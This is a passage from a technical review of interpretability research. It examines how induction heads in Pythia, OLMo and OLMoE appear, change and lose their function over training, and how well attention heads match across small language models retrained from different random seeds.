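Tigges and colleagues had seen turnover in the indirect-object circuit, and Yin and Steinhardt had examined how heads that scored highly at the end of training behaved earlier. Xu instead tested every head separately at each checkpoint, which also reveals heads that perform induction early in training but no longer do by the end. The preprint lists ten checkpoints per model, although its limitations section lists only eight for OLMoE. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, and the other two models have 256 each.

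### The selectivity ratio

Each of Xu's 2,000 test sequences has 256 tokens. A random token A occurs somewhere in the sequence with another random token B right after it, and A appears again at the end. At the last position, an induction head should therefore attend to B. For every head, Xu calculated:

selectivity = attention to B / average attention to the other positions

A head that spreads its attention evenly has a selectivity of 1. Xu's threshold of 50 corresponds to about a sixth of the head's attention, since 0.164 / (0.836 / 255) = 50. A selectivity of 172, which L4·H4 in Pythia 1B reaches early in training, corresponds to about 40%.

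The formula in Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divides by a fixed 1/255 instead. Under that formula, no score could exceed 255, but Xu reports scores above a million for some previous-token heads, so Xu must have divided by the measured attention to other positions.

The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia-410M, where removing all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy on the test sequences from 3.7% to zero. Xu then checked it on the three larger models at the end of training, removing heads by setting their outputs to zero:

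| Model | Heads with selectivity of 50 or more | Accuracy of the intact model | Without these heads | Without random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L4·H4, L7·H0, L7·H1 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | L2·H11, L4·H12, L12·H8 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L5·H10, L7·H0, L9·H8, L12·H14 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

These accuracies are low but far above the 0.01% expected from guessing at random among the 9,900 tokens that B could be. In Pythia and OLMo, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the accuracy. Xu attributes this to other heads in those layers that contribute to induction.

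To estimate the noise in the measure, Xu also calculated selectivity for randomly chosen target positions. At all five Pythia 1B checkpoints tested, the 99th percentile of these values was about 2 or less, so a threshold of 50 is far above the noise level. The three heads in the table are the most selective of a larger group. At the end of training, 33 of Pythia's 128 heads exceed the noise level, 11 have a selectivity of at least 10, and six have at least 30.

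### Early arrival and low overlap

Xu first measured how soon the final induction heads appear. Two thirds of them pass the threshold after 6 billion tokens in Pythia (2% of its training), 10 billion in OLMo (0.3%) and 41 billion in OLMoE (0.8%). OLMoE has only four final heads, so its fraction must be a half or three quarters rather than two thirds, and the preprint is unclear about which. The percentages depend heavily on how long each model trained. OLMo took more tokens than Pythia to reach this point, but its percentage is lower because it trained on ten times as much text.

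This measure ignores heads that pass the threshold early and later fall below it. Xu therefore also compared the heads at the first checkpoint where any head passes with those at the end. Xu does not list every early head, but the numbers follow from the similarities and from the heads reported as lost:

| Model | Early heads | Final heads | In both sets | Lost | Gained | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
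| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

In Pythia, L4·H4 and L7·H1 are in both the early set of five heads and the final set of three. This overlap is far greater than chance, since random sets of these sizes drawn from 128 heads would have an average similarity of about 0.02. Still, three of the five early heads are no longer in the set at the end.

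OLMo has the same similarity, but it kept its one early induction head and gained two more. The similarity between a set of one head and a set of three can't exceed 1/3. A value of 0.33 can therefore occur whether a model lost most of its early induction heads or none of them.

The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu used thresholds from 30 to 100. Random variation in the test is also unlikely to explain the changes, because the test can return identical lists for different checkpoints. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu found the same five induction heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model before and after further training on a different collection of web text. That training covered only about half a billion tokens, so the result can't show whether heads keep their function for long.

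### Changes in individual heads

The selectivities show which changes are large and which depend on the threshold:

| Model | Head | Early selectivity | Final selectivity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L4·H4 | 172 | 182 | Remains an induction head |
| Pythia 1B | L5·H7 | 164 | About 50 | Becomes an attention sink |
| Pythia 1B | L7·H0 | Below 50 | 113 | Becomes an induction head |
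| OLMo 1B | L12·H8 | 1 | 56 | Becomes an induction head |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L7·H15 | 165 | 3 | Becomes a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L6·H1 | 156 | 1 | Becomes a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L10·H2 | 59 | 20 | Becomes an attention sink |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L9·H8 | 25 | 165 | Becomes an induction head |

Duplicate-token heads attend to the first A, one position before B, so L7·H15 and L6·H1 shifted their attention back by one position. They had been OLMoE's two most selective induction heads at its first checkpoint and lost nearly all of that selectivity, so the change would be visible at any reasonable threshold.

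The loss of L5·H7 in Pythia is less clear. Xu describes it as a leading head that lost the induction pattern, but its final selectivity is about equal to the threshold, so it still gives roughly a sixth of its attention to B. A slightly lower threshold would have kept it on the list.

OLMo's L12·H8 is a marginal case in the other direction. Removing only L2·H11 and L4·H12 lowers OLMo's accuracy to 0.05%, or one correct answer in 2,000, and removing weaker heads as well makes no difference. Because so little accuracy was left to lose, L12·H8 may still contribute something, but Xu's experiments don't show that it does.

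### The onset in Pythia

Xu puts the onset of induction heads in Pythia 1B at about 6 billion tokens, or step 3,000. The previous checkpoint in the analysis is step 512. Pythia checkpoints are also available for steps 1,000 and 2,000, but Xu left them out of the main comparison.

Xu's noise measurements do include step 1,000, when the most selective head already has a selectivity of 125. The onset in Pythia 1B is therefore no later than 2.1 billion tokens, and the figure of 6 billion is only an upper bound. If no head passed the threshold at step 512, as the turnover analysis implies, the onset falls between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, which agrees with the date Tigges and colleagues give for most Pythia models.

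The late starting point also affects the comparison of early and final heads, because the early set omits any head that passed at step 1,000 but had dropped out by step 3,000. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so some of its turnover may also have happened too early to observe.

The history of L4·H4 shows how much can happen between these checkpoints. Besides selectivity, Xu calculated the participation ratio, which estimates in how many directions a head's output varies across the test sequences:

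participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along direction i. A head that always produces the same vector has a ratio of 1, and one whose outputs spread equally over ten directions has a ratio of 10.

| Tokens seen by Pythia 1B (billions) | Participation ratio of L4·H4 | Selectivity of L4·H4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
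| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 79.69 | 26.4 | 147.9 |
| 299.89 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The head's output began to vary with the input before the head attended to B. According to Xu, the participation ratio rose after about a twelfth as many tokens as selectivity did. However, L4·H4 could have passed the selectivity threshold soon after 1.07 billion tokens, which would reduce the difference to only about a factor of two. The participation ratio is also not specific to induction, since it rises whenever a head starts to respond to differences in content.

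Some of the preprint's onset dates contradict each other. Its table of recovered heads shows one of Pythia's final heads passing the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens, but the turnover analysis has none before 6 billion. For OLMo, the similarity of 0.33 fits an onset at 2 billion tokens, when the table shows one of the three final heads. But the text puts the onset at 10 billion, when the table shows two of them, which would give a similarity of 0.67. An earlier abstract by Xu lists five findings instead of six, so the turnover analysis was probably added later, which might explain the mismatch.

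### Ablating heads that lost the induction pattern

A change in attention does not prove that a head has stopped contributing. Xu therefore removed heads at the checkpoint where induction heads first appear in the analysis and again at the end of training. The table gives the change in accuracy on the test sequences, in percentage points:

| Model | Heads removed | Early checkpoint | End of training |
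|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Three early induction heads that became attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | Three final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Three early induction heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L6·H1, which became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L10·H2, which became an attention sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Heads that became induction heads later | −1.7 | −4.3 |
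| OLMoE 1B-7B | L3·H15, a duplicate-token head throughout | – | −3.2 |

The Pythia result is good evidence of turnover in function as well as in attention. The three early heads mattered a great deal at step 3,000, but removing them at the end of training did no harm. Xu removed them while the three final induction heads were still working, so the early heads may act as backups.

In OLMoE, the heads that lost the pattern still matter as a group. According to Xu, former induction heads stop contributing to the task if they become attention sinks but continue to contribute if they become duplicate-token heads. L10·H2 and L6·H1 fit this account, and because both are in the same model, the contrast between them cannot be due to a difference between dense and mixture-of-experts architectures. L3·H15 also supports the account. Its induction selectivity never exceeded 1, yet removing it lowered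 accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. The selectivity test therefore misses some heads that the behaviour depends on.

The comparison between L10·H2 and L6·H1 is limited, though. L10·H2 barely passed the threshold early in training, and Xu doesn't report ablating it alone at that stage, so it may never have mattered much. The table also has no separate result for L7·H15, OLMoE's most selective early head.

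It is also unclear how duplicate-token heads help. Xu calls finding the earlier occurrence a step of the induction circuit, but in the usual two-step mechanism the induction head finds the match itself, using information from a previous-token head. A duplicate-token head attends to the first A, where the vector can't contain B because B comes later and attention only runs backwards. At most, the head can pass on the fact that A has occurred before, and perhaps its position. Pointer arithmetic would use that position to find B, but its usual form doesn't work with rotary embeddings, which Llama-style models such as OLMoE use. The ablation shows that L3·H15 contributes to the task, and path patching from it to the induction heads would show whether it does so through them.

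The attention-sink label is also uncertain, because Xu identified sinks only on the synthetic sequences. An induction head attends to the first token when there is no match. A head that responds to some other feature, such as worked examples in a prompt, could do the same when that feature is absent, and so look like a sink on Xu's sequences. Pythia 1B's three former induction heads might have become function-vector heads, as some heads did in Yin and Steinhardt's study. They would then have no effect on Xu's test but still be useful elsewhere.

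The ablations also raise doubts about whether the behaviour itself stayed constant. Removing heads at an earlier checkpoint lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy was at least 10.2% then, compared with only 4.05% at the end of training. Accuracy on this test therefore fell by more than half, as it did in OLMoE. These results show that the induction capability persists at a lower level, whereas Xu concludes that it is stable while the heads change. The capability may have been steadier on ordinary text. OLMoE's four final induction heads also matter there, since removing them at the end of training lowered accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads, but Xu did not repeat that test at earlier checkpoints.

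### How much random ablations vary

The choice of control is especially important because the final accuracy is low. Pythia 1B has 11 heads with a selectivity of at least 10. For one control, Xu removed 11 random heads, matching the number of selective heads in each layer. Accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more random selections gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%, averaging 8.02%.

Xu's nine selections, all made in the same trained model, show that one random ablation is a poor control for that model, but they don't show how much training runs differ. With the first selection, removing other heads appeared to greatly improve induction, while with at least one of the later ones it appeared to nearly destroy it. Accuracy varied less in the other two models. Over the eight additional selections, it ranged from 0.75% to 1.95% in OLMo and from 3.85% to 15.60% in OLMoE.

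Xu could not find a consistent reason for the large increases in Pythia. Some of the removed heads may normally suppress copying, as the copy-suppression heads in Pythia's indirect-object circuit do. If such heads develop later in training, they could also explain why accuracy on the test sequences fell even though the model still had strongly selective induction heads. Ablating the same random sets of heads at step 3,000 would test this, because the ablations should raise accuracy less if the suppression hadn't yet developed.

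For the turnover ablations at the end of training, Xu used between four and eight random selections as controls and reported how many standard deviations separated each result from their average:

z = (change in accuracy − average change for random heads) / standard deviation for random heads

In the comparison for L3·H15, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48, which gives L3·H15 a z-score of about −5.6. The z-score is −5.5 for L6·H1, −2.9 for Pythia's final induction heads and +1.0 for its three former induction heads. These z-scores don't correspond to the usual probabilities, because a standard deviation from so few selections is imprecise and Pythia's accuracy can rise much further than it can fall. The two OLMoE heads still stand out clearly. The evidence for Pythia's final induction heads is weaker on this measure alone,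 but removing them leaves almost no correct answers.

Xu also removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from each model. Accuracy on the induction test fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.30% in OLMoE, as expected from the two-step mechanism. But the control accuracies match those for the induction heads to two decimal places, so Xu seems to have reused those controls, even though many previous-token heads are in earlier layers than the induction heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a third paper on the same models, drew ten controls for each comparison and found that results vary widely when the removed heads are in the first two layers. Some of the damage from removing early previous-token heads may therefore not be specific to induction.

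The strongest previous-token head isn't always the one that supports induction. In OLMo the strongest is L11·H10, which comes too late in the network to pass information to L2·H11 or L4·H12, the two most selective induction heads. Those two must depend on earlier heads, probably including L0·H5 and L1·H2, which attend to the preceding token much less selectively. Trott's curves, which track only the strongest head, could therefore miss the heads that matter for induction.

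### Induction heads in the indirect-object task

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu also tested whether the three models use these heads in the indirect-object task. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each group of heads at the end of training:

| Model | Accuracy of the intact model | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads |
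|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −1 | −82 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −3 | +6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −1 | +26 |

Removing the induction heads hardly affected any of the models. Tigges and colleagues could not have found this, because they measured induction and duplicate-token heads together. Pythia 1B may mostly use duplicate-token heads to detect the repeated name, but Xu did not remove those heads in this experiment. Many weaker induction heads, which a threshold of 50 leaves in place, could also contribute together.

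The previous-token heads differ much more between models. Without these heads, all three models lost nearly all their accuracy on random sequences. On the indirect-object task, only Pythia lost nearly all its accuracy, while OLMo and OLMoE gave the correct name more often. So heads that meet the same definition and support the same simple behaviour can have opposite effects on another task.

### Attention sinks and the training data

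At every threshold Xu tried, heads that became attention sinks remained sinks. Between the first checkpoint with any sinks and the end of training, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. None formed in the first two layers. By a lower threshold of 30, more than half of Pythia's heads were sinks at the end of training, so it would not be surprising for all three of its former induction heads to end up as sinks even if they were no more likely to do so than other heads.

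Xu reports that sinks formed abruptly in OLMo and gradually in OLMoE. In OLMo, their share of all heads jumped from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5% at 20 billion to 42.2% at 104 billion and 75.8% at the end of training. Xu attributes the difference to architecture because both models trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text.

The developers' documentation contradicts this. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built both models, and Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists OLMo's training data as Dolma 1.7, a different collection. For OLMoE, Ai2 describes a new mix that draws on lessons from Dolma and builds heavily on the DataComp baseline, from which DCLM takes its name. OLMo and OLMoE therefore differ in data as well as architecture, and OLMoE also processed about twice as many tokens per training step. The data or the number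 of tokens per step could have affected when the sinks formed.

Whether a rise looks abrupt or gradual also depends on how one measures training time. OLMo's share of sinks jumped over an interval of 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's entire run, rising by an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. OLMoE's share rose slightly faster, by 0.46 points per billion, between 20 and 104 billion tokens. OLMo's rise looks much steeper only on a logarithmic scale, which compresses later training.

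The same differences limit any conclusion about induction heads. Xu notes that several kinds of head change more in OLMoE than in the dense models, but OLMoE also trained on 17 times as many tokens as Pythia, which gave its heads more time to change. Another difference is that Ai2 ended OLMo's training by switching to higher-quality text and reducing the learning rate to zero. L12·H8 passed the threshold between 1,350 billion tokens and the end of training, so this final phase may have made it an induction head.

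Each model also comes from only one training run. The six 51-million-parameter runs showed that a new seed can change which heads carry out a task, and Xu expects the heads that lose or gain induction to differ between runs. The amount of turnover could differ too, so a second Pythia 1B run might keep all its early induction heads, as OLMo apparently did.

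## How well individual heads match between retrained models

Xu's three models come from one training run each, so they can't show whether a second run would develop similar heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali and colleagues retrained small language models many times from new random weights and measured how closely each head's attention matched that of the most similar head in other runs. The score covers every head, so the results are only indirect evidence about induction heads.

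### The models and the prompts

The study has 26 configurations and 1,210 trained models:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Configurations | Runs of each | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 or 16 | 8 | 50 | 2 billion tokens of C4 |
| 4 | 8 or 16 | 8 | 50 | 2 billion tokens of C4 |
| 8 | 8 or 16 | 8 | 50 | 2 billion tokens of C4 |
| 12 (GPT-2 small) | 12 | 2 | 5 | 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText |

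At 2, 4 and 8 layers, half of the configurations have only attention layers and half also have MLPs. The researchers trained every design with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW.

These models very probably contain induction heads. The smaller ones were trained on batches of five 1,024-token sequences, and for that setup Aoyama and colleagues' law predicts that induction heads start to form at about 22 million tokens. Even if the law were as far off as it was for Hoogland and colleagues' model, the onset would fall within the first 7% of training.

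For the main measurements, Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts written by ChatGPT. They asked it for unfinished passages of 15 to 80 tokens, including stories, dialogues, recipes, lists and code. They used a separate set of prompts, cut to between 5 and 50 words, only to test the effect of prompt length.

### The head-matching score

The score for a head h in one run, called the anchor run, takes four steps:

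1. Run the anchor model and another run on the same prompt. Write out the attention matrix of h, and that of a head in the same layer of the other run, as two long lists of numbers. Calculate the cosine similarity of the lists, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the lists' lengths (the square roots of their summed squares).
2. Average this similarity over the 100 prompts.
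3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over the other runs.

stability of h = (1/R) · Σᵣ maxⱼ [ (1/100) · Σₚ cos(Aₕ(p), Aⱼᵣ(p)) ]

Here r is one of the R other runs, j is a head in the same layer of that run, and p is a prompt. Because the search covers all heads in the layer, their arbitrary numbering doesn't matter.

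Suppose each layer has two heads and the prompt has three tokens. The anchor head is h, and the heads in the same layer of the second run are P and Q. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 for every head. The other weights are:

| Head | From position 2 to positions 1, 2 | From position 3 to positions 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| P | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
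| Q | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

For h and P, the products add up to 2.33 and the squares add up to 2.48 for h and 2.22 for P, so the similarity is 2.33 / √(2.48 · 2.22) = 0.99. For h and Q, it is 1.99 / 2.48 = 0.80. If a second prompt gives 0.85 for P and 0.70 for Q, the averages are 0.92 and 0.75, so P is the best match. If the best match in a third run averages 0.78, the stability of h is (0.92 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.85.

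Q still reaches 0.80, even though it attends to the first token and h attends to the previous one. The prompt is so short that the two patterns coincide at position 2, but heads with different functions can also look alike on longer prompts.

Because the procedure matches each head separately, two anchor heads can have the same match. Two induction heads in one run could both match the only induction head in another, so the score would not reflect the differences in induction head count that Wang and colleagues found between runs.

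### Lower stability in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with MLPs and eight heads per layer, trained with Adam, stability is close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models. It is most prominent in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer lies between about 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

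This range probably includes many induction heads, as Lieberum's observations of GPT-2 suggest. But we can't tell from a layer's average whether its induction heads match better or worse than its other heads.

Bali and colleagues also found that middle-layer heads differ the most from other heads in the same layer of the same model. They treat this as a separate finding, but it could explain part of the lower stability. If all eight heads in a layer attend in much the same way, any head in another run will be a good match, but if they have eight different patterns, each head will match well only if the other run has a head with a similar pattern. The high score in layer 1 may therefore partly reflect how alike its heads are.

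Choosing the best match also raises the score. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best of eight would average about 0.74 and the best of 16 about 0.78. This difference might help explain why the gap between layers was modestly larger in models with eight heads per layer than in models with 16.

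The paper's appendix doesn't include a chance baseline, such as the score for untrained models or for heads known to have different functions. Without one, we can't read 0.70 as 70% of the way to a perfect match. The comparison between layers is more useful, but we would need a baseline for each layer to tell how much of the difference comes from real divergence between training runs.

Restricting matches to the same layer can instead lower the score. A head whose position varies between seeds, like Trott's previous-token heads, could have an almost identical counterpart one layer away and still score poorly. Bali and colleagues also searched for matches across layers, but their main stability results match heads only within the same layer.

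### Are the unstable heads important?

The researchers set each head's output in the anchor run to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability. A negative correlation means that removing the less stable heads raises perplexity more.

The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in later layers. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so a single layer provides little evidence. According to the abstract, unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than their peers. The lay summary on the conference page limits this to "some deeper layers", which fits the results better.

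The trend may arise because a head that nearly always attends to the first token will look the same in every run and contribute little. Heads that respond to the content of a prompt can differ in more ways and affect the output more. Induction heads respond to content, but removing one would hardly raise perplexity on short prompts with few repetitions. They could therefore appear unimportant in this test even if they are essential on longer texts.

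### The residual stream

Runs of the same configuration predict text about equally well even though their heads differ. Bali and colleagues looked for an explanation in the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. They compared it between runs using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each model's internal vectors are for every pair of prompts, then compares those similarities between the two runs. By this measure, the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads with every optimiser they tested.

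The two kinds of stability are not on the same scale, because the head score compares where heads attend, while CKA compares the resulting vectors, which include the token embeddings and the output of any MLPs. CKA can also be high by chance when there are few prompts and the vectors have many dimensions. For example, two unrelated sets of 100 random vectors with 512 dimensions would have a CKA above 0.8. The baseline for real activations may be lower because they are not random in this way, but it would have to be measured.

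CKA also ignores rotations, which matter for a circuit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared nine Pythia-70M seeds and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. The study used sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's vectors worse than predicting their average would. After a single rotation fitted to one batch of activations, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the vectors' variance.

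A stable residual stream therefore encodes similar relations between inputs across seeds, but in different directions. An induction head moved from one seed to another would read the previous token's identity from the wrong direction. Singh and colleagues found a milder effect in their labelling task, where new second-layer heads learned more slowly when trained on top of another seed's first layer.

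### The effect of weight decay

AdamW differs from Adam by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step, which is called weight decay:

new weight = old weight − η · (Adam update) − η · λ · old weight

η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Bali and colleagues used a λ of 0.1. They report a clear gain in head stability for all the attention-only models and for the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but only a small gain for the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. They call the improvement substantial but show it in plots rather than giving an average, so there is no single figure for its size. Weight decay also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers without moving those layers. Perplexity on a separate collection of Wikipedia text typically stayed nearly the same.

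The training settings suggest one reason for the gain. At a learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW shrinks each weight by one hundred-thousandth of its value per step. Training on two billion tokens takes about 390,000 steps of five full-length sequences each, enough to shrink a starting weight that nothing else changed to about 2% of its size. AdamW thus removes most of the random initial weights that training doesn't use, while Adam leaves them in place. Differences between seeds that come only from these unused weights would therefore fade under AdamW.

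The researchers' explanation is that weight decay keeps a head's outputs from growing. They found smaller outputs with AdamW, and layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable in 25 of the 26 configurations. For the eight configurations with two-layer models, the correlation between query weight size and stability comes from only two points, so it had to be 1 or −1. In the other 18, the correlations were all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96.

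Smaller query weights could also raise the similarity score without making the heads' functions more alike. Attention weights depend exponentially on the match between query and key, so smaller queries spread attention more evenly. Suppose two heads have opposite preferences between two positions, with raw attention scores of 4 and 0 in one head and 0 and 4 in the other. Each gives 98% of its attention to its preferred position, and their cosine similarity is 0.04. Halving the query weights halves the raw scores, so each head gives 88% to its preferred position and the similarity rises to 0.27, though the heads still prefer opposite positions. To rule this out, the researchers could check whether different heads within the same model also become more alike under AdamW.

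For GPT-2 small, the listed learning rate is 0.00005 with Adam but 0.0001 with AdamW, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the gain. The GPT-2 results are also less certain because they come from five runs of each configuration instead of 50. The 8-layer models are better evidence for an effect of weight decay because they used the same learning rate with both optimisers.

### Why a matching induction head can go unnoticed

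Bali and colleagues group heads by layer rather than by function, and their appendix does not identify any as induction heads. The prompts would make induction heads hard to recognise, because they behave like attention sinks wherever the current token has not occurred before. In a 40-token prompt where only four tokens repeat earlier ones, an ideal induction head and an ideal attention sink would both attend to the first token at 36 positions and differ at the other four. If the matrices being compared are treated as attention weights, their cosine similarity would be 36/40, or 0.90.

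That is well above the 0.70 in the least stable layer of the 8-layer model. An induction head in layer 5 of one run could appear highly stable even if another run had only attention sinks in that layer. If both runs had induction heads there, the score would barely distinguish that real match from a match with a sink.

The usual test on random tokens separates the two kinds of head much better. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with 50 random tokens repeated once. On this input, the ideal induction head and the attention sink would differ at all 50 positions in the second half, and their similarity over the whole sequence would fall to 0.50.

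The same study selects induction heads with a flexible cut-off. It sorts heads by induction score and looks for the elbow, the rank at which the curve bends most sharply. The number of heads it keeps is:

K = max(min(K at the elbow, number of heads above 0.1), number of heads above 0.3)

If the elbow comes after six heads, the rule keeps six, even if nine heads score above 0.1 and four score above 0.3. It can therefore find two induction heads in one run and five in another, whereas keeping a fixed percentage of heads would give the same count in both. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* applies the rule before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), but it would work equally well on two seeds. Matching only the selected heads would give a stability score for induction heads.

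Even a good match in attention doesn't show what a head writes to the residual stream. When Chen and colleagues searched for the training text that promotes induction heads, their main measure included copying, and the search worked less well when they replaced it with a measure based only on attention. The head-matching score is also based only on attention, so it cannot distinguish a head that copies a token from one that suppresses it.

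Attention can also be a poor guide to which heads the model needs. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found an induction circuit in a small transformer and removed its second-layer heads one at a time. Only removing head 4 did serious damage, even though its induction strength was low. Further ablations showed that, among the other heads, those with higher induction strength contributed more. The researchers suggest that head 4 routes essential information while the others match the pattern. A comparison that selected heads by attention alone would leave out head 4.

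### Matching by function or causal effect

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* used ablation to identify which of three possible induction circuits a three-layer toy transformer had learned in each of several thousand runs. If one run uses layers 1 and 2 and another uses layers 2 and 3, the head in layer 2 is an induction head in the first run and a previous-token head in the second. The same-layer score would indicate a poor match there, even though both runs have a complete induction circuit.

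Small changes in the initial weights can decide between these outcomes. A sharp boundary separates initial weights that lead to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 from those that lead to either of the two circuits that begin in layer 1. There is no sharp boundary between the weights that lead to one layer 1 circuit and those that lead to the other, because the two circuits can share a previous-token head.

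The study also describes the weights in terms of elementary actions, such as attending to the previous position or reading what an earlier head retrieved. These actions mean the same thing in every run, so researchers can use them to compare weights as well as attention. However, the theory assumes artificial data and a simplified attention-only model, and no one has shown that the same description would fit Pythia's induction heads.

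*Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared causal effects across seeds of a two-layer model trained to follow nested brackets. After aligning the components of different seeds, the study used the effect of changing a component in one seed to predict the effect of changing its counterpart in another. Predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.52 to 0.69, far below the study's standard of 0.99. The model has eight heads and two MLPs, so each correlation is based on few components. The task also does not test induction. Still, the result shows that runs of even a very small model can depend on corresponding parts to different degrees.

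In larger language models, studies that compare heads across seeds by function have mostly looked at heads other than induction heads. Trott compared previous-token heads, and Rivière and Trott compared disambiguation heads. Both studies used attention patterns and did not run ablations in each seed.

The weights from all of Bali and colleagues' runs are public, so researchers could use them to measure induction scores and run ablations, which are missing for both these models and PolyPythias. Fifty runs per configuration would give a far better estimate of the variation between runs than Wang and colleagues' four runs or the ten at each PolyPythias size.

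The same models would be less useful for finding when induction heads form. The training settings specify a checkpoint every 66,285 steps, or about 340 million tokens. If induction heads form anywhere near the time Aoyama and colleagues' law predicts, they would already exist in the first checkpoint of every run.
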